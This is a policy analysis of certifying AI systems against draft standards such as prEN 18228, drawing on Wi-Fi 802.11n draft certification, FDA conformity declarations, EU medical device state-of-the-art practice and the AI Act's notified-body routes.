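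The Alliance had promised marks that would "clearly indicate that the certified products are pre-standard". It did this by putting the word "draft" in the logo and naming the programme "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED 802.11n draft 2.0", which also identified the edition. Some manufacturers supplied a certificate listing each certification the product had passed, and anyone could look up the certificate on the Alliance's website.

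The mark had a limited scope. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ 802.11n draft 2.0* (2007), certified devices had "most of the mandatory capabilities" in the draft. The main aim was to make products work together. Laboratories tested each laptop or other client device with at least four access points, the devices that connect it to a network, and the access points had to contain chips from at least three manufacturers. Laboratories ran the same test in reverse for access points. The Alliance did not compare products for range or speed, although both were selling points of the new technology.

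The Wi-Fi Alliance also made no promise about the final standard. Many manufacturers said they planned to let owners upgrade by software, but the Alliance did not guarantee such upgrades (Rash, 2007, *WiFi Alliance Announces 802.11n Draft-Certified Products*).

In July 2009, two months before the IEEE's final approval, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2009) announced that its basic requirements would stay the same. More than 600 draft-certified products could use the final logo without retesting. When the new programme opened on 30 September, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2009) dropped "draft" from the logo and added tests for four optional features: a third stream of data, a way of bundling packets, a coding technique for reliability, and measures to avoid interfering with neighbouring networks.

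InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Certified 802.11n* reports one change to the core requirements, which made them easier to meet. Client devices other than handhelds now needed to receive only one stream instead of two, so every older product still qualified. A revised product, however, had to pass the new tests for any optional features it contained.

The transition went smoothly partly because the draft was stable. Victoria Fodale, an analyst at the research company In-Stat, told TWICE that IEEE standards "have not changed significantly in the final stages of approval". But InternetNews pointed out that the final standard also included many capabilities that had not been ready in 2007. Draft-certified products avoided retesting because the Alliance wrote both sets of tests and chose to make those capabilities optional. An evaluation provider working from prEN 18228 has no such control over what the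 published standard will require.

### Why compatibility tolerates a draft better than safety

The result of a compatibility test does not depend on the committee's decisions. A laptop that exchanges data with other makers' access points will still do so after the IEEE revises the draft. The draft was useful mainly because it gave manufacturers a common design. Once hundreds of products followed it, manufacturers and their customers also had good reason to want a final standard that worked with those products.

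Safety can't be checked by testing one device against another, as compatibility can. Under prEN 18228, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the text determines what it must consider in doing so. Suppose the committee decides after public comment that the draft lets companies overlook a type of harm. A company that passed the draft may have been overlooking that harm while its certificate reassured buyers. The claim "assessed against the May 2026 draft" would still be true, but buyers would no longer have a reason to rely on it.

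Mistakes also affect different people. Someone who buys an incompatible router notices quickly and can replace it, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty ranking system may never learn of the fault and had no say in which system the employer bought.

The Wi-Fi Alliance seems to have taken more care where a fault could harm people other than the buyer. It required certified products to pass its existing security programme, so their security did not depend on the new draft. Wide channels in the crowded 2.4 GHz band could have disrupted older networks nearby, and the Alliance refused to certify them because the IEEE was still debating how to prevent this. An AI assessor could likewise test only against the settled parts of a draft and list both the settled and the disputed parts in its report. It would need to know which clauses the committee still disputed, and outsiders have few ways to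 find out.

### When the word "draft" goes missing

Critics of draft-based claims expect readers to drop the qualifier, and one of the Canadian participants, the RAI Institute, did so in public. The SCC's report has the word "draft" on its cover, but the institute wrote in its own article about the project that the SCC "conducted a pilot of the ISO/IEC 42001 standard". Someone who read only that sentence would assume that EY had worked from the published text. The institute had no obvious motive to mislead, since its own assessment used different criteria, and may simply have shortened a long name.

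An assessor can make it harder for clients to drop the word "draft" by building it into the mark, as in the Wi-Fi example, so that clients would have to alter the mark to remove it. The assessor can also forbid shortened versions of the claim in its contracts. These measures control what clients print, but evidence about how people read certificates is needed to tell whether buyers notice and understand the word.

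Removing the qualifier later can also cause confusion. Higgins objected in *Wi-Fi Alliance 802.11n Certification Change Complicates Consumer Choices* (2009) that older products would carry the same mark as newer ones that had passed additional tests, so buyers would have to search product specifications for the differences. The Alliance introduced taglines for products that passed certain tests, but manufacturers did not have to use them. A certificate that kept its original date and edition would have avoided the problem.

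### Access to drafts and committee papers

Others can check a claim that names its draft only if they can read the draft. In Canada, even the assessor and its client had to join a committee to do so. European drafts are easier to get once they reach public enquiry, because national standards bodies issue them. Earlier working texts circulate mainly among committee members. Standards bodies may also stop supplying a draft once a newer text replaces it, so a buyer who wants to check an old claim may no longer be able to get the criteria.

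The documents that would explain changes to a draft are harder to get. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the European Commission for agendas and minutes from a working group of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and for the affiliations of its experts. The Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. Yet about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025.

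The group took its case to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

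Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions.

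For now, outsiders can often read an enquiry draft but cannot easily find out why a clause later changed. If a requirement disappears, a buyer might want to know whether the committee found it unworkable or whether companies objected to its cost. Assessors cannot make the committee's papers public, but they can make their own claims easier to check. An assessor could publish a list of control activities and supporting documents, like EY's, in its own words and with the result for each item. Readers could then see what it had examined even after the draft was gone.

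### The risk of entrenching a weak text

Early certification can also give companies a reason to resist a stricter draft, since they may have spent months meeting the current one. In the Canadian pilot, the assessor and its client joined the committee that comments on the standard. Nothing in the SCC's account suggests that they tried to protect their investment. They asked for clearer terms and did not get them. However, a pilot with one client exerts little pressure, and hundreds of certificate holders might behave differently.

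Early use of a draft can improve the standard if assessors report the weaknesses they find while the committee can still act on them, as the British certification bodies did during the comment period. Certificate holders also need to know from the start that they will have to meet the final text, as MHM Advisory now must for ISO/IEC 42006. The Wi-Fi Alliance instead said in 2006, a year before it certified any pre-standard products, that it expected them to remain compatible with those certified to the final standard. That reassured people who were buying routers, but an AI assessor that promised to carry its draft certificates over to the final standard would give every client a reason to oppose stricter safety requirements.

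## The view that an unrecognised standard can support evidence but not a declaration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, and applications often refer to standards. If a device meets a standard on the FDA's list of recognised standards, the manufacturer can sign a statement saying so and often leave out the detailed test results. A manufacturer that relies on a standard that isn't on the list has to explain why and send the data.

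The idea behind this system is that a test can be informative whatever the status of its standard. That status matters when a manufacturer wants the FDA to accept a signed declaration in place of the test results. This position falls between the European accreditation rule, which keeps drafts out of accredited certification, and the Canadian pilot, in which an assessor worked directly from a draft.

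### Declarations and recognition numbers

Congress set up the system in 1997. Under *Performance standards*, a section of the U.S. Code, the FDA recognises all or part of suitable standards from established standards organisations. A manufacturer that relies on a recognised standard to meet a legal requirement submits a declaration of conformity to it. The FDA must accept the declaration unless the supporting data fail to show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. It can ask for the data at any time, and the manufacturer must keep them for two years after the FDA's decision or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

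The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) contains the detailed rules. A declaration may cite only a standard with an FDA recognition number. The declaration also identifies the device and the company responsible, lists any options chosen within the standard, states any limits on its own validity, and is signed and dated.

Each recognition number belongs to one edition of a standard, so a manufacturer cannot switch to another edition and keep the same number. When the FDA (2018) presented the guidance in a webinar, a participant noticed that the sample declaration gave no dates for the standards. Scott Colburn, who directed the FDA's standards programme, replied that the recognition number already identified the version.

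The device must also meet every applicable requirement. If a clause concerns a feature the device lacks, the manufacturer can explain why it does not apply. But a manufacturer that changes a test method to suit its product has deviated from the standard and may not submit a declaration. Under the earlier policy, the FDA (2007) could usually accept a declaration with deviations if the manufacturer justified them. The FDA proposed the stricter rule in 2014, and *Do You Conform?*, in the trade publication The Gray Sheet, reported that companies would have less leeway. Under the stricter rule, a reviewer no longer has to study a list of exceptions to find out what "conforms" means.

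Colburn was similarly strict about vocabulary. Some manufacturers write that a device is "in compliance" with a standard, but the FDA does not treat "in compliance" as an official term. The company may have adjusted the method or only used the standard as a guide. When an AI company calls its product "aligned with" a standard, customers also can't tell how closely the company followed it.

The 2018 guidance is still current. *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), the FDA's 24 August 2026 notice of changes to the list, cites it as the description of how the programme works. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may propose another approach that satisfies the law. However, the statute imposes the duty to certify conformity and the penalties for certifying falsely.

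### Partial and pending recognition

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. According to its 2020 guidance, *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, the agency has 60 calendar days to decide and publishes its reasons. It generally refuses if the standard's methods are scientifically unacceptable or technically unfeasible, or if they conflict with the law, FDA policy or another recognised standard.

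The FDA can also recognise only part of a standard. It then publishes an information sheet that lists the clauses it left out and explains why. In a webinar on its guidance *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), the FDA cited IEC 60601-1-11, which covers electrical medical equipment for use at home. The agency recognised the American adaptation in full but the international version only in part, because the international definition of a home healthcare environment differed from its own. Of the roughly 1,400 standards the FDA recognised at the time, it recognised more than 90 per cent in full.

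If an assessor of AI systems left the disputed clauses of a draft standard out of its tests, much as the Wi-Fi Alliance left out disputed features, it could publish a reason for each exclusion, as the FDA does.

Recognition becomes official when the FDA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, usually about twice a year. Manufacturers can cite a standard in declarations before then, once the FDA has decided to recognise it and added it to its online database with a recognition number. "Pending" recognition therefore means that the FDA has reviewed and accepted the text but has not yet published the notice. European law does not allow such early citation under the AI Act, so users of EN 18286 had to wait three months for publication in the Official Journal.

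The FDA also recognises some documents that are not full standards, such as technical reports, if they are specific enough to support a declaration. 24x7, a magazine about managing medical equipment, reports that the agency has recognised AAMI CR515, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's document on cybersecurity in AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers can still use other methods.

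### Whether the FDA can recognise a draft

The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Recognition of Consensus Standards* (2007) said that the agency would ordinarily recognise only standards that had completed their organisation's approval procedure. The agency made an exception for standards about a particular type of product, for which it would recognise the Final Draft International Standard and then recognise the published version separately.

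The 2018 guidance replaced that document and did not repeat the exception. The FDA's 2020 guidance on recognition contains no rule for or against recognising drafts. It mentions drafts only when describing due process, which requires a standards organisation to give people enough time to review them.

The statute gives some support to the view that a standard must be finished. It refers to a standard "established by" a standards organisation, which more naturally describes a published text than a proposal. In the same section, Congress expressly invites people to submit a "draft or proposed" standard under the procedure for mandatory standards that the government writes itself (U.S. Code). This could suggest that Congress mentioned drafts where it wanted the FDA to consider them, but it is not conclusive, because the words "established by" were already in the law when the FDA was willing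 to recognise final drafts.

A manufacturer should therefore assume that it cannot declare conformity to a draft unless the FDA has given that draft a recognition number. The agency's August 2026 notice, which adds and replaces dozens of entries, lists no document as a draft.

### Using a standard without a declaration

The FDA calls using a standard without a declaration "general use". A manufacturer may choose general use for a recognised standard, but has to rely on it if it changed the test method or if the standard has no recognition number. In each case, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain the basis for using the standard and include the underlying data. The FDA's programme page, *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, confirms that manufacturers may still use rejected, superseded and withdrawn standards this way.

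In the 2020 webinar, for example, an employee of the drug company AbbVie asked about IEC 60601-2-24, a 2012 infusion pump standard that was on neither the recognised nor the non-recognised list. Colburn replied that the FDA did not consider it suitable for a declaration but did not prohibit its use. A pump manufacturer could test to the standard and submit the results, and reviewers would look at fuller data than they would for a declaration.

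General use also helps when a new edition has just appeared. Ronald Reitan of Boston Scientific, which makes implants such as pacemakers, said that European regulators might expect the latest edition of a standard before the FDA had recognised it. Colburn said a declaration would not be the right way to cite the new edition, but using it might still be appropriate because it probably addressed more recent problems. The FDA had no deadline for reviewing newly published standards unless somebody asked for recognition. Around 2010 recognition sometimes took five to seven years, but by 2020 the agency could recognise a standard within a month if it had followed the standard's development.

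It is less clear that a draft qualifies for "general use", because the FDA defines the term as the use of a "consensus standard" and a committee may not yet have reached consensus on a draft. This may matter little in practice, because the statute lets manufacturers meet any device requirement with data other than those a recognised standard calls for. A manufacturer could test its product by a method from a draft and send the method and results for the reviewer to judge. If the committee later changed the method, the reviewer would still know what the manufacturer had done and found.

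### How much evidence a declaration needs

A manufacturer may still have to send data even when the standard is recognised. What the FDA requests depends on whether the standard contains a test method and acceptance criteria. The table restates the agency's rules.

| What the recognised standard contains | What the manufacturer sends with the declaration |
|---|---|
| Design requirements | Nothing more |
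| A test method and acceptance criteria | Nothing more |
| A test method but no acceptance criteria | The criteria it used and a summary of the results |
| Acceptance criteria but no test method | Supporting documents, but not a complete test report |
| Neither | A complete test report |

The manufacturer has to document whatever the standard left it to decide. If a standard specifies how hard to pull on a tube connector and how long the connector must hold, a reviewer can learn from a declaration of conformity which test the manufacturer ran and what the connector withstood. If the standard described the test but not the required strength, the manufacturer could choose a low threshold and still truthfully declare conformity, so the reviewer would need to see the threshold and the result.

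The FDA uses ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, as an example of a standard for which a declaration alone is not enough. ISO 14971 describes a process for a very wide range of devices, so it does not list detailed acceptance criteria for the tests a particular device needs. As with prEN 18228, two manufacturers can conform to it while accepting different levels of risk. The FDA therefore recommends a summary report with test results and expects manufacturers to explain their choices.

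ISO 10993-1, on the biological safety of devices, raised the same difficulty in 2007. Manufacturers chose from a series of tests that had no pass or fail criteria, so the FDA wanted to know which tests they had chosen and would probably ask for summaries of the results. Sometimes a companion standard supplies the missing criteria. For example, the series on small connectors for medical tubing has a separate part with acceptance criteria for feeding-tube connectors. If the FDA recognises such a part, a manufacturer may be able to declare conformity to it without sending the underlying data.

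Even a valid declaration covers only the issues that the standard addresses, and Colburn says that "conformance does not equal approval" (FDA). The FDA judges the application as a whole, and a device may need animal or clinical studies that no recognised standard describes.

It is uncertain how much time declarations save. Colburn reported an analysis of cleared 510(k) applications, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For more than a third of the standards cited in them, manufacturers could have submitted a declaration but did not. Some may not have understood the option, and others may have thought it was not worth the trouble. When a manufacturer asked in 2020 how much faster reviews were with declarations, the FDA had no figure. It believed, plausibly, that declarations reduced the number of questions between reviewers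 and companies, but it had not measured the effect.

### Promises to conform later

Some manufacturers want to apply before they finish testing. They may offer what the FDA calls a promissory statement, in which the manufacturer says it does not yet know whether the device conforms to a standard but that the device will conform before it goes on sale.

The FDA considers promises to meet a standard inappropriate in many cases. Many standards offer several methods, and some lack instructions for assessing results or clear acceptance criteria. A reviewer could not tell from a promise to meet one of these standards which test the manufacturer intended to run or what result it would accept.

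The FDA makes a limited exception for tests that a manufacturer cannot reasonably finish in time. Its examples were equipment that can be tested only once it is installed in a hospital, and long-term tests such as shelf-life tests. If the FDA accepts a promise, the manufacturer should also state that it will not market the device until it has confirmed conformity. Colburn advised companies to ask their review team first, because most standards would probably be unsuitable.

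A promissory statement can never accompany a declaration to the same standard. The statute requires the manufacturer to certify that the device "is in conformity", which it cannot truthfully do before it has the test results. Some commenters on the 2014 draft guidance asked the FDA to keep allowing promises within declarations. The agency refused, but kept the separate promissory statement for cases where it makes sense.

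AI companies may be tempted to make a similar promise, for instance that a product will meet the European risk management standard (currently the draft prEN 18228) once it is published. Their promise would be weaker than a device manufacturer's because they do not yet know what the final version will require. The device manufacturer has not finished testing, but it can read the standard it promises to meet.

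### Penalties for a false declaration

US law prohibits falsifying a declaration of conformity. It also treats a device as "adulterated", a category that includes contaminated and substandard products, if its manufacturer declares that the device conforms to a recognised standard and the device falls short of it in any respect. A manufacturer whose device meets nearly all of a standard therefore takes a legal risk by declaring that it meets all of it.

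The FDA states that falsifying a declaration to obtain clearance or approval is a prohibited act whether or not the manufacturer meant to do it. In its 2007 answers, the agency said that a company could face a court injunction, a civil fine and possibly criminal sanctions in either case, and that it would consider evidence of intent when deciding whether criminal sanctions were appropriate. It also said that an intentional falsehood breaks the general federal law against false statements, which can lead to criminal sanctions.

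The company that applies to the FDA remains responsible even if someone else did the testing. The agency said in 2007 that it would accept declarations only from applicants. A certifier could give the applicant a certificate, but the applicant had to judge how reliable it was. Under the current guidance, a manufacturer that used an outside laboratory or certification body should give that organisation's name and address and mention any accreditation. An outside certificate is one piece of evidence for the manufacturer's own claim.

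Under this arrangement, the person who signs may not fully understand the tests. A participant in the 2018 webinar said her clients struggled to understand which standards they met and how, and relied on laboratories to tell them. Colburn hoped that better laboratory accreditation and a new FDA programme would help. The threat of penalties gives manufacturers a reason to question their laboratories, but they also need to know enough to understand the answers.

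### Who reads the data in a voluntary scheme

The FDA can accept evidence based on unrecognised standards because its own staff read that evidence. They can ask why the manufacturer chose a method, whether the acceptance criteria suit the device and what happened in the tests. If the answers are poor, the FDA can ask for more data or refuse to let the product onto the market.

FDA reviewers often find that device manufacturers have cited editions the agency has not recognised, overlooked that it has recognised only part of a standard, or used standards that do not fit the device or the test. These manufacturers expect an expert to read their applications and face penalties for false declarations. An AI company that mentions a draft standard on its website may face neither expert review nor penalties, so such claims probably contain at least as many errors.

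In a voluntary scheme, the buyer could do the reviewer's work. A large hospital group or bank might employ people who can read a test report and ask the supplier about it. 24x7 suggests that the document on AI cybersecurity gives hospitals another reference point for judging suppliers' claims. Knowing what a supplier should have tested is useful, but hospitals also need the results, which suppliers may prefer to keep confidential. Small buyers often lack the staff to read the results, and if every buyer reviews the same report, they duplicate much of the work.

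The scheme owner could instead employ reviewers, publish a list of accepted editions of standards, as the FDA does, and require full data for everything else. This comes closest to the FDA's arrangement, but a company that fails one voluntary scheme can apply to another or do without a certificate, whereas a device manufacturer that needs the FDA's permission cannot get it from another agency. A scheme owner that depends on applicants' fees would therefore find it harder than the FDA does to insist that applicants answer unwelcome questions.

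Accredited laboratories are another possibility, and the FDA relies on them to some extent. Under its Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, accreditation bodies that meet the FDA's criteria accredit laboratories to test devices against certain recognised standards. The agency must accept their results as evidence of conformity unless it finds that a particular result should not be accepted. It can also audit the laboratories' work and suspend or withdraw their accreditation (U.S. Code). The FDA expects the scheme to reduce the number of questions that reviewers have to ask about test methods.

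But that scheme covers only recognised standards. The FDA trusts outside laboratories to apply criteria it has already examined, but it has not asked them to decide whether an unrecognised standard is good enough. For a draft, somebody still has to judge both the method and the results, and a laboratory that chose the draft would find it hard to do this impartially.

The FDA's example therefore supports some uses of draft AI standards better than others. An evaluation provider could test a hospital's AI software by a method from a draft and give the hospital a report with the reasons for choosing that method, the acceptance criteria and the full results. This closely resembles general use if the hospital has someone qualified to read the report. A public badge with the words "tested using a draft European standard" does not closely resemble general use, because most people who see it will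 never receive the data. The badge also lacks the safeguards of an FDA declaration, since no regulator has approved the criteria and no comparable law requires the product to meet them in full.

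## The view that products should be judged against the law and the state of the art

A medical device sold in the European Union must comply with the law but rarely has to follow a standard. The manufacturer can use any standard, including a foreign one or one that the Commission hasn't cited in the Official Journal, or its own method, as long as it can show that the device satisfies every applicable legal requirement. The AI Act follows the same principle. On this view, an assessor can compare a product directly with the law and certify it before the standards are finished.

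Legal requirements are broad. A law may require acceptable risks or adequate accuracy without specifying how to measure either. Assessors therefore use the "state of the art", the level of technical practice that the field currently accepts as good. This level may be ahead of or behind any published standard.

### Device certificates before any cited standard

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) entered into force in 2017 and replaced older EU directives on devices. Notified bodies needed a new designation to work under it. BSI's British arm was the first to receive one, on 21 January 2019, according to *First Notified Body (BSI UK) is notified under the MDR* (2019), a notice from the trade association MedTech Europe.

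The first certificate followed in September, when BSI certified Novartis's Concept1 inhaler (Brennan, 2019, *Novartis Inhaler is First Device to be Certified Under MDR*). Under the old rules, the inhaler was in the lowest risk class and needed no notified body, but the MDR moved it to Class IIa, which requires one. About a week later, the German notified body TÜV SÜD announced its first certificate for a device in the highest risk class. The device was Biotronik's Renamic programmer software, which doctors use to program and test implants such as pacemakers (Brennan, 2019, *First MDR Certificate Issued for Class III Device*).

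At that point the Commission had not yet asked for standards to support the MDR. It adopted its request on 14 April 2021, six weeks before the regulation began to apply on 26 May, and cited the first harmonised standards in July 2021. Notified bodies had by then been issuing certificates under the MDR for 22 months. By October 2024 the Commission had cited only 26 standards for the MDR, or 9 per cent of those requested, according to its slides *Standardisation state of play* (2024).

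The precedent is weaker than these dates suggest, because even without cited standards, manufacturers and notified bodies had worked for years with published ones under the older directives, and most of that knowledge carried over. Notified bodies can also reuse parts of their earlier assessments, for example on sterilisation or packaging, if neither the requirements nor the evidence has changed much. The MDR shows that assessors can manage without citation in the Official Journal, but it provides less evidence that they can do so in subjects such as AI risk management, where the European text itself is still a draft.

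### What counts as the state of the art

The main official explanation is the Medical Device Coordination Group's (MDCG) *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), a revision of MDCG 2021-5. The group consists of representatives of the member states, with a chair from the Commission, and its guidance is not legally binding.

The MDCG notes that EU law doesn't define "state of the art" and quotes several definitions from other documents. Most describe a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. Under these definitions, the state of the art is what people generally accept as good practice and need not be the most advanced solution. A laboratory that uses an established test therefore doesn't fall below the state of the art merely because researchers have published a more advanced one.

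Published standards are the most convenient evidence of the state of the art. In May 2019, four months before the first MDR certificate, the Commission told an MDCG subgroup that the most recent editions should count as reflecting the state of the art "regardless of the OJ referencing", that is, whether or not the Official Journal cites them. The MDCG now describes this as the common view, with two limits. Complying with the newest edition of an uncited standard does not by itself show that a manufacturer complies with the law, so the manufacturer must supply further evidence. A notified body also may not force a manufacturer to use a particular standard on the grounds that it reflects the state of the art.

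Notified bodies must still consider cited standards, official guidance and best-practice documents, even when the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. In practice, considering a standard may differ little from requiring it, because a manufacturer that rejects the usual method has to persuade a reviewer who has that method in mind.

According to the MDCG's summary of the Orona case, an EU court confirmed in September 2023 that manufacturers may adopt solutions equivalent to those in a cited standard, because requiring identical measures would rule out effective alternatives and hinder innovation. Even a cited standard does not automatically establish the state of the art, since that depends on the standard's content and clarity.

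The Commission's 2019 statement covers published editions of standards, so it gives no special weight to drafts. But the MDCG also accepts guidance, working agreements and sector papers as sources on the state of the art. An assessor could presumably cite prEN 18228, the draft on AI risk management, as one sign of what experts currently consider good practice. The assessor would still have to show why each clause it used was sound.

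### ISO 14971 between two editions

The newest edition of a standard and the cited edition can differ, as they have for ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. In an earlier change, according to *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), a paper from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, the 2012 edition replaced the 2009 edition as the harmonised standard on 31 July 2012, and the older edition counted as obsolete from the same day.

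A European standard needs annexes that map its clauses to the law before the Commission can cite it. BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements* explains that the 2019 edition of the risk management standard came out without these annexes because comments from their independent review were taking time to resolve. The standards bodies preferred to publish the technical content on time and add the annexes later in an amendment.

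Manufacturers with certificates under the old directives could then choose either edition. The 2012 edition still gave a presumption of conformity with those directives. The 2019 edition gave no presumption of conformity with the MDR, but BSI told its clients that it represented the state of the art.

Suppose a company that made infusion pumps wanted its first MDR certificate in 2020. If it kept a risk file based on the 2012 edition, a reviewer could ask why outdated practice was still good enough. If it switched to the 2019 edition, it would be using the better text, but that edition had no annex showing which clauses supported which legal requirements, so the company would have to work that out itself.

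Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026) describes how notified bodies now expect manufacturers to deal with such cases. A manufacturer that uses an outdated edition should provide a summary or gap analysis comparing what it did with the relevant legal requirements, analyse the risks, and explain why any remaining gap is acceptable. Team-NB expects the same from a manufacturer that uses a newer edition than the cited one. A newer edition may be better overall but could still have dropped or weakened a clause that supported a legal requirement.

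A manufacturer that used no standard should justify its own method and, where relevant, validate it to show that it is at least as good as the standard's method. The FDA asks for much the same under "general use".

The European amendment to ISO 14971 is dated 2021, and until then manufacturers had to follow two sets of dates, one technical and one legal. BSI's *Standards and the state of the art* advises manufacturers to consider the latest edition even if the Official Journal does not yet cite it, and suggests asking the notified body beforehand how it will review the question. This is sensible advice, but the answer a manufacturer gets may depend on which notified body it asks.

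### Who assesses a high-risk AI system

Standards are optional under the AI Act, as they are in device law, but their absence can determine who does the assessment. The table summarises the assessment routes in the Act as amended in July 2026, using the marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Type of high-risk system | If the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | If it does not, or they do not exist |
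|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | Notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in products under certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | The procedure in that law | The procedure in that law, but without any option of self-assessment that depends on harmonised standards |

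The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into groups by physical traits or infer their emotions. A provider needs a notified body if it has applied only part of a harmonised standard or has not applied available common specifications. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part. When the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

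EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, covers quality management, not the requirements for the system itself. If no other standards are cited, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would therefore need a notified body once the obligations begin on 2 December 2027. Finishing the standards will reduce independent scrutiny of these systems, because providers that apply them in full may then assess themselves. The legislators seem to have reasoned that a cited standard leaves a provider less room for judgement. That is plausible for a standard with clear tests and limits, but under prEN 18228, for example, each provider can set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

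Software that ranks job applicants falls under the second row. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and when there are no harmonised standards, it also decides what the state of the art requires. No outsider has to confirm that decision before the product goes on sale. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

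This leaves room for voluntary evaluations. A provider of hiring software could commission an independent laboratory to test the software's accuracy and use the report to support its declaration. The laboratory can truthfully say that it compared the results with a particular article of the Act. It should not call its report an AI Act certificate, since the Act gives the job of issuing certificates to notified bodies and does not involve them in assessing such software.

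### Common specifications as a substitute

The Commission can fill a gap in the standards by adopting common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It can do this only if it has asked the European standards bodies for a standard and they have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

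A further condition is that no cited standard covers the requirement and the Commission expects to cite none within a reasonable period. The first condition appears to be met for most requirements on AI systems, because the standards bodies have missed their deadlines. The further condition is less clearly met while drafts such as prEN 18228 are moving towards publication. The Act does not specify how long a "reasonable period" is.

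Common specifications put more pressure on providers than harmonised standards do, because a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Common specifications are also meant to be temporary. The Commission must repeal any part of them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

Common specifications have been used mainly in medical device law, where they cover high-risk diagnostic tests, the reprocessing of single-use devices and certain products without a medical purpose. The MDCG reports that by July 2024 the Commission had never used them as a fallback for missing standards under the other product laws that allow it. For AI, a common specification would give assessors a single finished text sooner than the standards committee could, but the Commission would have to settle the same technical disagreements that have delayed the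 committee.

National authorities can publish guidance before the harmonised standards arrive. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has published guides with practical recommendations for this period, based on a pilot with companies. The guides are not binding and give no presumption of conformity, but an assessor could still use them as evidence of good practice, as long as it discloses that it is doing so.

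### Accreditation for biometric AI

DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification group, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first assessor accredited under the AI Act for biometric systems. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, granted the accreditation, which covers remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

DEKRA's announcement does not name the criteria in the accreditation scope, but other sources suggest that the assessor may be working under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. European Accreditation prefers this standard for the AI Act's notified-body procedure because the procedure includes a review of technical documentation as well as an audit of quality management. DEKRA also lists an existing RvA accreditation under it for its Dutch certification company, which may cover the AI work.

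The criteria for the biometric systems are probably the requirements of the AI Act itself. No harmonised standard for the Act was finished in March 2026, and European Accreditation had adopted its rule against drafts a month earlier. The Act, however, is a finished, published law. If this reading is right, an assessor can be accredited to check accuracy under Article 15 of the Act even though it could not be accredited to certify against a draft standard on accuracy.

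Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced that RvA had given it a "temporary accreditation" for AI biometric systems. This is probably the "temporary accreditation under restrictive conditions" that RvA offers to assessors awaiting designation, under its rules in the Dutch government gazette (Staatscourant, 2025).

Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence, but neither company becomes a notified body until a member state designates it. DEKRA's announcement describes the company as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems but does not mention designation. *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, a report by the trade site Biometric Update, went a little further and called DEKRA the first "officially authorized" organisation. A manufacturer could easily conclude from either text that a DEKRA certificate already satisfied the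 Act.

DEKRA also urged manufacturers to seek certification before August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to start. Legislators have since postponed those rules. A manufacturer that wants a notified-body certificate should check the Commission's public list of notified bodies for the activities each one may carry out.

The list of designated bodies may stay short for some time. In a statement on the 2026 amendments, Team-NB said that designation could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. BSI's British arm issued its first MDR certificate, for an inhaler, a little under eight months after its designation. At that pace, a notified body would need its AI Act designation by about mid-April 2027 to certify a biometric system before the December deadline. A single certificate is weak evidence for a forecast, but the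 timetable leaves little room for delay.

### Whether two assessors would agree

The state of the art is an attractive benchmark because it can change as practice improves. When ISO 14971 was revised in 2019, notified bodies could expect better practice at once, even though the legal list still referred to the 2012 text. Likewise, an assessor who finds a weakness in a draft AI standard can ask for more than the draft requires, and certificate holders gain no reason to defend the weak version.

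The drawback of this approach is that each assessor has to decide what good practice is. Team-NB's guidance contains indirect evidence that they decide differently. Producing this common version required a review of more than twenty guidance documents written by individual notified bodies, and each body still reserves the right to ask for information that the common guidance does not mention. These documents concern what manufacturers should submit, so they do not show how often two notified bodies would reach different verdicts on the same device.

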